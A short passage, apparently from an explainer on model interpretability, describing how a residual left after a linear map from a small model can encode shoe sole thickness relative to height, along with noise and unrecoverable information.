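Sorting shoes by this number puts first the ones whose soles are thick for their height, so a tall boot with a thick sole could rank below a low sandal with a thinner one. The remainder also contains noise, and anything the small model stores in a form the linear map can't recover. To recognise sole thickness in the remainder, somebody would have to change the large model's state and look at the pictures, as they would have without the small model.
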